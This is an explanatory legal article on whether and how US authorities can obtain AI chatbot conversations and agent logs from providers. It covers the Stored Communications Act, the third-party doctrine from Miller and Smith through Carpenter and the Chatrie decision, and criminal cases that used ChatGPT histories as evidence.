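# Government access to AI conversations and agent logs: the third-party doctrine, warrants and the role of AI providers

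## What AI providers store and how a government can ask for it

Police, prosecutors and intelligence agencies sometimes want to read what people have typed into chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. They can do so because AI providers, the companies that run AI models on their own servers for users, receive every message and normally store it. A chat log is the stored record of a user's prompts, the model's answers and any files exchanged. Some systems also act for the user by reading web pages, sending messages or buying things, and the provider then also holds a record of those steps, called an agent log. In the United States, the main laws governing when the government may see these records are the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which limits government searches, and the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 statute on data held by communications and computing companies.

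### What one conversation leaves behind

Suppose a tenant opens ChatGPT on her phone one evening, uploads her lease and asks whether she may withhold rent until the landlord repairs the heating. She adds that the cold makes her asthma worse. Judging by OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) and what chatbots ordinarily keep, the provider could hold all of the following after this five-minute exchange.

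| Record | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Account details | Name, contact details, date of birth, login credentials, payment details, past transactions |
| Connection data | IP address (the number that identifies her internet connection), browser type, date and time of each request |
| Device data | Name of the phone, operating system, device identifiers |
| Location | A rough area worked out from the IP address; a precise GPS position if she has allowed it |
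| Usage data | Features she used, actions she took, time zone, country; on the cheaper plans, the ads she viewed |
| Prompts | The question about rent and the remark about asthma |
| Uploads | The lease; in other chats, photos, audio, video or data from services she has connected |
| Answers | The model's reply about withholding rent |
| Saved memory | A note, such as her asthma, that the system carries into later chats |
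| Contacts | Her phone's address book, if she chose to connect it |
| Safety flags | The result of any automated check for breaches of the provider's rules |

If the account came from her employer, its administrators might be able to read the chat too.

Deleting the conversation removes some of this, after a delay. OpenAI erases deleted chats and "Temporary Chats" within 30 days, but keeps material longer for security, fraud or legal reasons. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* also gives a 30-day limit, but if an automated system flags a chat as a breach of the usage policy, Anthropic may keep the prompts and answers for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven. The conversations most likely to interest an investigator are therefore among those most likely to be kept. A court can also order a provider to keep data longer. In The New York Times's copyright suit against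 OpenAI, a federal court ordered the company to preserve even chats that users had deleted or marked as temporary. The court later narrowed the order, but according to Best Lawyers, a legal directory, litigants could still demand what OpenAI had already preserved.

### Searches, warrants and lesser demands

The Fourth Amendment, ratified in 1791, gives people a right "to be secure in their persons, houses, papers, and effects" and forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures". A warrant requires "probable cause, supported by Oath or affirmation", and must specifically describe the place to be searched and the people or things to be seized.

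The Fourth Amendment applies to a government demand for records only if the demand involves a search or a seizure. *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (Congressional Research Service, 2026), a briefing for members of Congress, gives the two tests that courts use to identify a search. The government conducts a search when it physically intrudes on a protected place, such as a home, to get information, or when it invades an expectation of privacy that the person actually holds and that society accepts as reasonable. A seizure of property is a meaningful interference with someone's possession of it. Any search must be reasonable, which ordinarily means that officers need a warrant. There are some exceptions, and the most relevant here is the owner's consent.

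A warrant is a judge's order allowing a search. To get one, officers must swear to facts that amount to probable cause, which the Supreme Court described in *Illinois v. Gates* (1983) as a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime in a particular place. This standard requires more than a hunch but much less than proof. The warrant must also be particular, which limits what officers may search. It could cover a tenant's chats about her lease in one month, but not anything of interest in anyone's account. A warrant that broad would be a general warrant, which the Fourth Amendment prohibits because it lets officers rummage freely.

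Subpoenas and 2703(d) orders are weaker than warrants but matter as much in practice. A subpoena is a demand for records that requires no probable cause and usually no advance approval from a judge. A prosecutor, grand jury or agency can issue one for material relevant to its inquiry, and the recipient can ask a court to cancel or narrow it. When the recipient is a company, the person whose records are sought may learn of the demand late or never. A 2703(d) order, named after its section of the Stored Communications Act, is a court order that requires more than a subpoena but less than a warrant. A judge signs it once the government offers specific facts giving reasonable grounds to believe that the records are relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation. The judge's involvement is a real check, but the government need not show that it will probably find evidence of a crime.

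When officers use too weak a legal instrument, the main remedy in a criminal case is the exclusionary rule, under which prosecutors generally may not use evidence from an unconstitutional search to prove guilt at trial. The Supreme Court developed the rule to deter police misconduct and extended it to state courts in *Mapp v. Ohio* (1961).

The good-faith exception often lets prosecutors use evidence from a search that violated the Constitution. In *United States v. Leon* (1984), the Court allowed evidence that officers had gathered in reasonable reliance on a warrant that later proved invalid. It reasoned that excluding evidence deters little misconduct when police have done what a judge authorized. Later decisions extended the exception to officers who relied on a statute or binding precedent that courts later overturned. A defendant who establishes a new constitutional rule may therefore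 gain nothing from it. Timothy Carpenter persuaded the Supreme Court in 2018 that the government had needed a warrant for months of his phone's location records, but the appeals court then upheld his convictions because the agents had relied in good faith on the Stored Communications Act. The same could easily happen with chat logs, because while the constitutional rule is unsettled, prosecutors have a good chance of being allowed to use evidence that officers obtained by following the statute as written.

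### How a chat reaches the state

Authorities can obtain a chat log from the suspect's own phone, from a report the provider makes itself, or by buying it. They can also obtain it through a civil lawsuit, intelligence collection, or legal process served on the provider. The constitutional debate about AI conversations is mostly about this last route, where the government can invoke the third-party doctrine. Under that doctrine, the Fourth Amendment does not protect information a person voluntarily gives to someone else.

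That argument is much harder to make about a phone in the owner's pocket. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. They don't need one if the owner consents. In a Missouri vandalism case described by the Congressional Research Service, police seized a student's phone as evidence and, by their account, the student supplied the passcode and agreed to a search. The Independent reported in *Vandal charged after confessing crime to ChatGPT* that police found messages in which the 19-year-old allegedly told the chatbot about smashing strangers' windshields, asked about going to jail, and mentioned having got away with it the year before. Prosecutors charged the student with felony property damage over vandalism that, according to police, damaged 17 vehicles. OpenAI had no part in the search, and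 no rule about providers would have changed the outcome.

The prosecution over the Palisades Fire, which killed 12 people in Los Angeles in January 2025, began with similar evidence but soon drew on more. In an affidavit attached to the *Criminal Complaint* (2025), a federal agent alleged that Jonathan Rinderknecht, an Uber driver, had lit a small brush fire on New Year's Day that smoldered underground for a week and then flared up. While calling 911 that night, Rinderknecht asked ChatGPT whether a person is at fault if their cigarettes start a fire. Investigators found the question in a three-minute screen recording on his iPhone. The agent also cited older prompts, including a July 2024 request for a painting of a burning forest and a crowd fleeing it, but did not state whether they came from a device or from OpenAI.

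By the time of trial, the government had far more. *Palisades Fire Trial Focuses on Digital Clues and Defendant’s State of Mind* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reported that investigators had obtained more than 40 search warrants and that the lead agent had gone through over 8,000 of Rinderknecht's interactions with ChatGPT, which the agent likened to a diary. The agent testified that about a week after agents seized devices in January 2025, Rinderknecht asked ChatGPT how to make sure that everything was gone from an iCloud account. *ATF agent testifies linking arson suspect to dark web and AI use* (Hayes, 2026) also reported testimony that the question followed the search. Investigators must therefore have obtained that prompt from an online account or another device.

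The chats were limited evidence, despite their number. The judge told jurors that the chats bore only on motive, state of mind or intent and did not prove the arson itself. Phone location data, camera footage and a lighter did more to connect Rinderknecht to the fire, but the first jury still deadlocked. A second jury convicted him on two counts on November 20, 2026 (Paoletto, 2026, *California man found guilty of starting deadly Palisades Fire*). The meaning of the cigarette question remained in dispute. In the complaint, the agent ruled out smoking as the cause and treated the question as an attempt to invent an innocent explanation. The defense lawyer said that prosecutors at the retrial presented a cigarette as a possible cause.

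#### Legal process served on the provider

OpenAI (2026) has published a policy for government agencies that request data directly from the company. Its US company requires at least a subpoena before it discloses non-content, which is data about a communication or an account, such as a name or an IP address. It requires a warrant or the equivalent for content, which is the substance of what the user and the model wrote. Microsoft makes the same distinction. OpenAI promises to tell users before disclosure unless the law forbids it or the circumstances are exceptional, and Anthropic makes a similar promise. An agency that is still preparing its paperwork can ask OpenAI to preserve an account's data for 90 days, and then for 90 more, so that the evidence survives if the user deletes it.

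Both companies also make an exception for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury, when they may disclose data without legal process. The totals below come from OpenAI for the second half of 2025, its *Trust & transparency* page for the first half of 2026, and a report by Anthropic.

| Provider and period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
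| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 (data disclosed in 146) | 75 (disclosed in 62) | 10 (disclosed in 1) |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 (disclosed in 7) | 2 (disclosed in 2) | 0 |

These numbers are small for services of this size, but content requests to OpenAI nearly doubled from one half-year to the next, and non-content requests almost tripled. The number of people affected can also be higher than the number of requests, since the two content requests to Anthropic covered eight accounts.

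#### Routes that bypass a demand for the chat log

OpenAI files its own reports far more often than governments ask it for data. In the first half of 2026 it sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for suspected child exploitation, or more than 800 for every government request for content. Federal law requires a provider to report apparent child sexual abuse material once it knows of it, but does not require the provider to search for it. OpenAI's privacy policy also allows the company to share data with authorities when it decides, "in our sole discretion", that someone has broken the law or the company's own terms. The Fourth Amendment restrains the government and its agents, so it does not cover a private search, which a company carries out on its own initiative.

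In a civil lawsuit, the other side's lawyers demand the records. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has acknowledged that a court could make the company hand over a user's most sensitive chats, and called that "very screwed up". OpenAI accepts civil subpoenas from two courts in California, and from elsewhere if a California court has first adopted them. OpenAI (2026) warns lawyers that it may object if they have not first tried to get the records directly from the opposing party. The government can obtain chats through a civil lawsuit when an agency is a party to it, or when the chats end up in a public court file.

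Intelligence agencies have separate powers. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the US government can seek both content and non-content data, and with a national security letter it can demand limited information about a user's identity. Anthropic reported receiving between 0 and 99 such letters, orders and directives in 2024, so it could have received none or dozens. Buying data leaves even less of a trace, and US agencies have bought phone location records from commercial data brokers without a warrant, on the view that the government may buy what any other customer could.

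## The third-party doctrine from bank records to phone location

The usual statement of the third-party doctrine comes from the Supreme Court's *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), which held that people have no legitimate expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily turn over to third parties. This applies even if they shared the information for a limited purpose and trusted the recipient to keep it confidential. Without a legitimate expectation of privacy there is no search, so the Fourth Amendment requires neither a warrant nor probable cause. The doctrine does not require companies to hand over information, and Congress can set stricter requirements for government access than the Constitution does.

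### Katz, Miller and Smith

The third-party doctrine grew out of *Katz v. United States* (1967), a case that widened privacy rights. Federal agents had attached a listening device to the outside of a public phone booth and recorded a man's calls. The Court's early cases had focused on whether officers physically intruded on private property, and these agents never entered the booth. The Court still found a search, because Katz had justifiably relied on the booth's privacy. Justice Harlan's concurrence supplied the "reasonable expectation of privacy" test that courts still use. But the Court also wrote that the Fourth Amendment does not protect what a person "knowingly exposes to the public". Nine years later, it quoted that line in ruling against a man who had shared his financial information only with his banks.

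Mitch Miller was the defendant in the Supreme Court case *United States v. Miller* (1976). In January 1973 a warehouse he rented in Georgia caught fire, and firefighters and sheriff's officials found a 7,500-gallon distillery and 175 gallons of untaxed whiskey inside. Treasury agents took grand jury subpoenas to Miller's two banks, which let them copy his checks, deposit slips and statements without telling him. Prosecutors used the checks at trial to prove purchases such as sheet metal and pipe. Miller argued that the subpoenas were defective, partly because a prosecutor's office, not a court, had issued them. The Supreme Court ruled seven to two that he had no Fourth Amendment interest in the records, so it did not consider whether the subpoenas were defective.

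The Court gave two reasons, and much of the later argument depends on distinguishing them. The business-record rationale was that Miller neither owned nor possessed the papers, which the banks had made to document transactions to which they were parties. The assumption-of-risk rationale was that Miller, by revealing his affairs to a bank, took the chance that the bank would pass them on to the government. The Court borrowed this second idea from cases in which suspects had confided in people who turned out to be working for the police.

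The business-record and assumption-of-risk rationales do not always apply to the same material. Both apply to a bank's ledger. A sealed letter that a customer leaves in the bank's vault is not the bank's business record, but a court that took assumption of risk literally could say that the customer had accepted the risk of the bank disclosing it. The Court in *Miller* did not go that far. It noted that checks are commercial instruments and "not confidential communications", and in a footnote it set aside wide-ranging official inquiries into the intimate areas of someone's life.

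*Smith* rests almost entirely on assumption of risk. After a 1976 robbery in Baltimore, the victim, Patricia McDonough, began getting threatening calls from a man who said he was the robber. Police traced a car she had seen to Michael Lee Smith and, without a warrant or court order, asked the telephone company to install a pen register, which records the numbers dialed from a line. The next day the device recorded a call from Smith's home to McDonough's.

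The company would not normally have recorded that call, because it was local and did not appear on an itemized bill. Smith argued that he could therefore expect the number to stay private. The Court replied that he had conveyed the number to equipment that could record it, and that the scope of a constitutional right could not depend on the company's billing practices. The Court also said it did not matter that no human operator had heard the number, because automatic switching equipment was only the operator's modern counterpart. The justices did stress that a pen register collects little, and does not pick up what callers say or even whether anyone answers.

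Three justices dissented in *Smith*. EFF's *Smith v. Maryland Turns 35* (2014) recounts that Justice Stewart considered dialed numbers an "integral part" of a communication, and Justice Marshall objected that privacy is "not a discrete commodity" a person has either completely or not at all. By then, Congress had already responded to *Miller* with the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978. According to EPIC's *Right to Financial Privacy Act*, the statute generally requires federal agencies to notify bank customers and let them object before the bank discloses their records. The Constitution still does not require agencies to get a warrant for those records.

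### Carpenter's two grounds

By the 2010s, phone companies were storing far more than dialed numbers. Each time a cell phone connects to an antenna site, the carrier logs the time and place. While investigating a string of robberies, prosecutors used court orders under the Stored Communications Act to get these cell-site records for Timothy Carpenter's phone. The records contained 12,898 location points over 127 days, an average of 101 a day (Supreme Court, 2018). The government mainly argued that Carpenter had shared his location with his carriers, just as Miller had shared his finances with his banks.

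By five votes to four, the Court refused to extend the doctrine to these records, on two grounds. One was how much the records revealed. People carry their phones into homes, doctors' offices and political headquarters, so a phone's location log is a detailed record of its owner's life. The log also lets police reconstruct anyone's past movements without having decided beforehand whom to follow, which they could not do in 1979.

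The Court's other reason was that people do not share phone location records in the ordinary sense of the word. They need a phone to take part in modern society, and a phone that is switched on produces these records without the owner doing anything further. The Court concluded that Carpenter had not meaningfully volunteered a dossier of his movements.

The Court called its decision narrow. It held that getting seven days of cell-site records is a search, but did not decide whether the government could get records for a shorter period without Fourth Amendment scrutiny. It also left *Miller* and *Smith* in place. Lower courts then disagreed about how to treat location data that covered only a few hours or that existed only because the user had turned a feature on, and *Chatrie* raised both issues.

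### Two hours of Google Location History

On May 20, 2019, a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, at gunpoint and left on foot with $195,000. Witnesses and camera footage indicated that he had been talking on a cell phone as he approached, but police could learn nothing else about him. They obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to produce data about the phones present in a given area at a given time. This one covered a circle with a radius of 150 meters that also included a church.

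Google gave police the data in three steps. It first provided anonymous data on 19 users who had been inside the circle during the hour around the robbery, then the wider movements of nine of them over two hours, and finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie. Chatrie's phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed toward a residential area right after it.

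The data came from Location History, a service that more than 500 million people had turned on. Google stored the data on its own servers at the time but has since moved it to users' devices. The trial judge thought the warrant was unconstitutional but admitted the evidence under the good-faith exception. On appeal, a panel of the Fourth Circuit found that there had been no search. The panel reasoned, in a passage quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, that a record of one brief trip is no more revealing than bank records or call logs. The full appeals court then split seven to seven on whether there had been a search.

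In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on June 29, 2026, six Supreme Court justices concluded that police had conducted a search. Justice Kagan wrote the majority opinion, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Sotomayor, Kavanaugh and Jackson. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but not the reasoning. Justices Alito, Thomas and Barrett dissented. The Court left the validity of the warrant to the appeals court.

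Kagan argued that everything the Court had relied on in *Carpenter* applied as well or better to Google's records.

| | Cell-site records in *Carpenter* | Location History in *Chatrie* |
|---|---|---|
| Readings a day | 101 on average | About 720, or one every two minutes |
| Precision | An area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles | Within about 20 meters |
| Height | Not recorded | Can indicate the floor of a building |
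| Period that police obtained | At least seven days | Two hours |
| How the record arises | Automatically, when the phone connects to a cell site | Continuously, once the user has turned the service on |
| Use to the customer | Most people do not know it exists | A travel journal that the user can consult |

The government did not contest most of this and argued mainly about the fourth row. It maintained that two hours of movements reveal little about a person's life, and that even a stop at a doctor's office does not show the reason for the visit. In effect, it asked that police be able to obtain some number of hours of location data without any Fourth Amendment scrutiny.

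The majority rejected the idea because two hours is long enough to show a visit to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a defense lawyer, and police could choose their two hours to coincide with a political rally. More fundamentally, whether something is a search has never depended on how much officers find. An officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only a rug has still searched the house, and the recordings in *Katz* were only 18 minutes long. Kagan added that a short period hardly limits the government when it can pick any two hours from a database covering everyone's past. She also asked whether, under a six-hour grace period, an officer could request 6 a.m. to noon, take a half-hour break, and then request six more hours.

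At oral argument the government conceded that following someone into a private home for two hours would probably be a search, but pointed out that Chatrie had not gone home. The concession greatly weakened the government's case, because officers cannot know in advance where a phone has been. The data Google supplied at the second step showed some users' trips to homes, a school and a hospital.

Some of the Court's supporters think it went too far in dismissing duration. In *Breaking Down Chatrie v. US, the Supreme Court’s Landmark Fourth Amendment Decision* (Dorf on Law, 2026), legal scholar Matthew Tokson agrees that the length of the extract should not matter when police can look back through a person's whole history, but he worries about surveillance that records only what happens after it begins. A police officer may lawfully photograph a house from the sidewalk, but recording it for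 months with a hidden camera may be a search, and a court can distinguish the two only if it may consider duration.

### Whether opting in counts as sharing

Unlike cell-site records, Location History existed only for users who had turned it on, about a third of Google's account holders. The government argued that people could evidently live without it, so those who chose it had voluntarily exposed their movements.

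Kagan first noted that Google obtained that choice by prompting people repeatedly and warning Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without the service. The prompt did not explain how often or how precisely Google would log their location, or that police might get the log. People who agree on those terms have not knowingly handed anyone a catalog of their movements, however many others declined.

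Her second answer would hold even if a company wrote a better consent screen, which might have been enough to overcome her first. Almost everything people do on a smartphone, including sending an email or adding a calendar entry, requires some further step after switching it on. A rule that protected only what a phone transmits by itself would therefore protect almost nothing that people buy smartphones for. She also doubted that courts could decide case by case which features are popular enough to count as unavoidable. The government had suggested that the case would be much closer if 80 percent of active users had enabled Location History, but under that approach users might lose protection if the feature later became less popular.

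Kerr (2026) defended the losing view on this point in *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*. Orin Kerr, a Stanford law professor, supported the government but not its grace period, which he thought impossible to administer. He reads *Carpenter* as protecting people who would otherwise have to choose between modern life and total surveillance. Someone who turns on an optional feature faces no such choice, so in his view the older rule should apply. He traces that rule to *Ex parte Jackson* (1878), in which the Court protected sealed letters in the mail but not newspapers and pamphlets that the sender had left open to inspection.

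Kerr also questioned whether Location History had increased police power enough to justify an exception. A former Google official who had helped design the company's policy on geofence warrants told him in an email that they were little more than "investigative lottery tickets" and that success stories were rare. Kerr's own impression was that offenders had seldom enabled the service, though he acknowledged that none of this was in the trial record. Even if all of this is right, it mostly shows that the tool often failed to identify the offender, and the records of people who had enabled the service would be just as revealing.

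Kerr accepted that people keep their rights in files they store online, as they would in a rented locker. But he thought those rights depend on control, and he doubted that users had enough control over their location records. Google generated the records, and users could apparently view or delete them but not add their own material or redraw a route. Google had told the courts that users could also "edit" the records, and Kerr conceded that a broader reading of that word would help Chatrie. The majority took the word at face value and called the records a personal journal.

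### What the Court held and what it only remarked

*Chatrie* held that police conduct a search when they access a user's Location History, even if the data covers only two hours and a company hands it over. Emergencies can still excuse the lack of a warrant.

To explain why Location History is personal, Kagan compared it with emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which a user "reasonably views as his own" although they sit on Google's servers. No party had asked the Court to rule on such files, and lower courts are not strictly bound by dicta, meaning remarks that a decision did not require. But they would find it hard to ignore the comparison. Kagan argued that location records deserve protection partly because they resemble emails and photographs, and that argument works only if emails and photographs are already protected.

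In an even broader sentence, Kagan wrote that a phone user does not share private information "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". This sentence is also more central to the decision. She needed something like it to reject the opt-in argument, so a lower court would have more trouble setting it aside. Read literally, it would cover much more than location, but the formal statement of the holding a few lines later covers only location.

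### Gorsuch's property theory

Justice Gorsuch would abandon both the third-party doctrine and the reasonable-expectations test it grew out of. He asked instead whether Location History was one of Chatrie's "effects", a word in the Fourth Amendment that people in the founding era used for personal property. He concluded that it was. Google's terms called the data the user's information and let Chatrie review, export or delete it. Google promised to guard it against unauthorized access, and Virginia's computer crime law lists computer data as a form of property. Leaving property with someone else, as a driver leaves a car with a valet, does not usually mean giving it up.

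Under this theory, whether Chatrie shared the data voluntarily would matter much less. Its weak point is that he may not have owned the data. Tokson, in Dorf on Law, finds no authority on the question and notes that courts have far more experience with expectations of privacy than with property rights in obscure kinds of data. Kerr considers Google's terms irrelevant because he thinks private contracts can neither create nor destroy Fourth Amendment rights. Alito objected that police never took Chatrie's files. Google gave them a spreadsheet of facts drawn from the files, and in his view nobody owns the historical fact that someone was near a credit union at 4:50 p.m.

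### The dissents

Three justices dissented, but only Alito and Barrett took the position in this case that there had been no search. Thomas joined only the first half of Alito's dissent, which argues that the Court should not have taken the case because Chatrie was almost certain to lose under the good-faith exception whatever the Court decided. Barrett joined only parts of the second half, which addresses the merits.

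On the merits, Alito applied *Miller* directly. He saw Google as a party to a business relationship with Chatrie rather than a neutral custodian of his data. Google provided a service and in return could use Chatrie's location for its own purposes, such as targeted advertising, and it told users that it might share the information with law enforcement. Alito concluded that Chatrie had therefore assumed the same risk as a bank's customer. He would have limited *Carpenter* to records that cover a long period, are comprehensive and are created involuntarily, and he found that two hours of optional data centered on a public place met none of these conditions.

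In a part of his dissent that no other justice joined, Alito asked whether police now need a warrant for someone's Amazon purchases, Google searches or Venmo payments. He thought that all three fell squarely within the third-party doctrine, yet they can be as revealing as location. Card payments are about as hard to avoid as cell phones, and they too can show a visit to a clinic or a donation to a church. The majority did not answer. It could reply that the dissent also has trouble drawing a line, since Alito's approach would require courts to decide how many hours are too many. Alito admitted this but blamed *Carpenter* for it.

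In her own one-paragraph dissent, Barrett concluded that Chatrie could not reasonably expect privacy because the data concerned his movements in public and he had chosen to give it to Google. She did not object to *Carpenter* or to the Court's taking the case.

### The case for and against the doctrine

Kerr's article *The Case for the Third-Party Doctrine* (2009) is the best-known scholarly defense of the doctrine. He argued that without it, criminals could use third parties to hide the parts of a crime that they would once have had to commit in public. In *Smith*, for example, anyone on the street could see Smith drive slowly past McDonough's house, but by telephoning he could harass her without leaving home. The doctrine lets police learn that the call took place, much as they could have watched the car. Kerr also argued that the rule is clear because officers can apply it without knowing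 the history of each piece of information. Alito adds that legislatures are better placed than courts to regulate new technology. Congress sometimes does so, as in the Right to Financial Privacy Act.

The argument from substitution is persuasive for a dialed number but weaker for a log of someone's position every two minutes, because police could never have observed all of those movements in public. Lopez (2026), in *After Chatrie, the Real Fight Over Digital Privacy Is Just Beginning*, also wants legislatures to write the detailed rules, but observes that recent federal bills on data surveillance have been few and unsuccessful.

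Critics mostly dispute the premise that people share their records voluntarily. Gorsuch asked whether anyone seriously believes that Americans expect no privacy in the records held by their banks, pharmacists and doctors. The privacy scholar Daniel Solove, writing for TeachPrivacy (2026), points out that telephones and bank accounts were already indispensable when the Court decided *Smith* and *Miller*. If needing a service makes disclosure involuntary, then *Miller* was already wrong in 1976. This is a problem for defenders of the doctrine, but also for the majority in *Chatrie*, which treated the need for a phone as a reason to distinguish the older cases.

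A different objection is based on contract. Law & Liberty's *Chatrie and the Long and Winding Road to Privacy* argues that the common law would have treated a company's promise of confidentiality as binding, and that the Court replaced such promises with judges' guesses about what society considers private. Kerr would presumably respond, as he argued in his brief, that a private agreement cannot set the limits of a constitutional right.

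### What is left of Miller and Smith

The Court did not overrule either case, so the Constitution still allows investigators to get ordinary bank records and lists of dialed numbers without a warrant. Statutes may add their own requirements.

Commentators disagree about how much else the doctrine still covers. Tokson describes it as on life support, increasingly confined to a few pre-digital cases that survive out of respect for precedent. Solove, in TeachPrivacy, reads the opinion to mean that the doctrine may no longer apply where the data amount to an exhaustive chronicle of someone's life, where sharing them is an indispensable part of daily life, or where people regard the data as their own. On that reading, much of what companies hold would fall outside the doctrine. Kerr, quoted in Stanford Law School's *Stanford’s Orin Kerr on Court’s Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location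 Data*, called the ruling surprising and expansive, and suggested that people may now have more constitutional privacy on their phones than in their homes.

Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* calls the same decision "narrow and incremental". It notes that the Court has never fully explained why getting location data from Google is a search when getting payment records from a bank is not. Lopez expects trial judges to narrow the ruling over time, because they will mostly interpret it in cases where the search has already turned up evidence of a crime.

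The narrower reading fits the holding better and the broader one fits the reasoning, so lower courts can choose between them for records that resemble neither a location log nor a bank statement. Before *Chatrie*, Pennsylvania's highest court applied the older approach to search records, which are very revealing. According to Fallon (2026), it held in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* that users generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in records of their unprotected Google searches. The justices in *Chatrie* did not say whether that holding is still right. Only the Supreme Court can overrule *Miller* and *Smith*, and until it does, judges must follow them in cases they cannot distinguish.

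## Does the Fourth Amendment protect a conversation with a chatbot?

The Fourth Amendment probably protects conversations with a chatbot, but no American court is known to have decided the question. In May 2026 the Congressional Research Service found no federal ruling on whether users keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in their chatbot histories. *Chatrie*, decided the following month, did not mention AI. The rulings on chat logs reported since then have dealt with other matters, such as legal privilege and public access to court files. Federal investigators have generally used warrants to get chats from AI companies. Defendants then argue about whether the warrant was valid, and judges never reach the question of whether investigators needed one.

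Whether the Fourth Amendment protects chats matters most when a company accepts less than a warrant. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, notes that xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, requires only "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant". If the amendment protects chats, police need a warrant even when the company would accept a subpoena. Otherwise, users depend on a statute that Congress can amend and on policies that companies can rewrite.

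### The argument for a warrant

1. A prompt is the content of a communication, like a letter or an email, and the Fourth Amendment protects such content while a company holds it.
2. Chat logs reveal at least as much about a person as the location records in *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*.
3. People who type into a chatbot do not share the text with the company in the ordinary sense of wanting the company to see it.
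4. The company's contractual right to use the text does not end the user's interest in it.
5. The government therefore conducts a search when it makes the company hand over a chat log, and ordinarily needs a warrant.

Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026) make much the same argument in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, which advises defense lawyers. They warn that *Chatrie*, a case about location, cannot protect a prompt by itself, so they rely on an older decision about email.

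### Prompts, letters and emails

In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), federal investigators had obtained about 27,000 of Steven Warshak's emails from his internet provider with a subpoena and a court order, but no warrant. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, held that this violated the Fourth Amendment. It compared email to letters and phone calls, and the provider to a post office or telephone company. It also held the Stored Communications Act unconstitutional to the extent that the Act let the government obtain emails without a warrant. The court still allowed the emails as evidence under the good-faith exception.

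The Supreme Court has never adopted the rule in *Warshak* as a holding, but Justice Kagan assumed a very similar rule in her remarks about email in *Chatrie*. Large technology companies have followed *Warshak* nationwide for years, and Pfefferkorn describes OpenAI's insistence on a warrant for content as standard practice since *Warshak* was decided.

Pfefferkorn points out that judges applying federal privacy statutes have accepted for over 20 years that a message to a machine can be a communication. They treat what a browser sends to a website as an electronic communication, and they have treated search queries as its content. These rulings interpret statutes, so they don't settle the constitutional question, but they show that courts can apply the word "content" when no human is at the other end.

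The comparison with email is also weaker because a chatbot has to process the whole prompt to answer it. A post office needs only the address to deliver a letter, and courts roughly followed that distinction between content and delivery information when they separated protected content from the unprotected dialing information in *Smith*. A prompt is both the content of the message and the instruction the company's equipment needs. *Warshak* supports the claim that prompts are private writing, but it does not establish that an AI provider merely carries them.

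Some parts of a chat log may also be easier to protect than others. An uploaded lease is a stored document, and even Kerr accepts that people keep their rights in such files. The model's answer is harder to protect because the company's system wrote it, and a prosecutor could call it a business record. But answers usually repeat or imply the question, so protecting a tenant's remark about her asthma would do her little good if police could read a reply that mentions it.

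### How much a chat log reveals

The comparison with location records is the easiest part of the argument to defend. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* describes a conference panel, held before *Chatrie*, that applied *Carpenter*'s reasoning to chatbots. The panelists argued that chats contain people's innermost thoughts about health, philosophy and relationships, that police can search them retrospectively, and that only the provider's retention policy limits how far back a search can go.

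EFF's examples of prompts include "how to get abortion pills" and "how to escape an abusive relationship". In *Chatrie*, the government argued that a stop at a doctor's office does not show the reason for the visit. The government could not make that argument about a prompt, which often states the reason.

Prosecutors value chatbot conversations because they reveal what a person was thinking. *ChatGPT como testigo* (Racovsky, 2026) reports that The Washington Post identified at least 12 US cases in two years that used chatbot histories, and that experts consider these histories unusually clear evidence of thought and intention. A prosecutor who uses chats to show a defendant's state of mind will have trouble arguing, in a Fourth Amendment dispute, that they reveal little.

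Chat logs differ from phone location records in ways that favor the government. A phone logs its position all day, while a chat log contains only what the user decided to type. Some people ask only for recipes and spreadsheet formulas, and others write fiction. *Chatrie* largely resolves this objection, because whether police have conducted a search does not depend on what they find. A more serious difficulty is that sensitivity alone has never been enough to protect records. Bank records can show a person's religion, politics and medical care, yet they remain unprotected under *Miller*. The user must also show that typing a prompt is different from handing a check to a bank.

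### The provider as the addressee

On one view, an AI provider is the recipient of a user's prompt because its own product answers it, whereas an email company only carries a message to someone else. The Supreme Court has long held that people who confide in someone take the risk that the confidant will repeat what they said.

The leading case is *Hoffa v. United States* (1966). While Jimmy Hoffa, the president of the Teamsters union, was on trial in Nashville, a local union official named Edward Partin spent time in his hotel suite and told federal agents about Hoffa's plans to bribe jurors. The Court held that the Fourth Amendment does not protect a wrongdoer's misplaced belief that a person he confides in will keep the secret. In *United States v. White* (1971), an informant wore a hidden radio transmitter so that agents could listen to his conversations with a suspect. A plurality of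 the justices found no search because the suspect had taken the risk that his companion would report everything. *Miller* relied on *White* when it held that bank customers take a similar risk.

*Warshak* gives the objection some support. The Sixth Circuit distinguished *Miller* partly because Warshak's internet provider was an intermediary, not the intended recipient of his emails. A court that relied on this distinction could follow *Warshak* and still rule against a ChatGPT user.

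The facts of *Chatrie* provide the best reply to the argument that a company's being the final recipient of data is enough to defeat a user's privacy claim. Google was the only recipient of Location History, not a carrier passing it to someone else, and it used the data to provide a service to the user. The Supreme Court nevertheless held that users had not truly shared the data.

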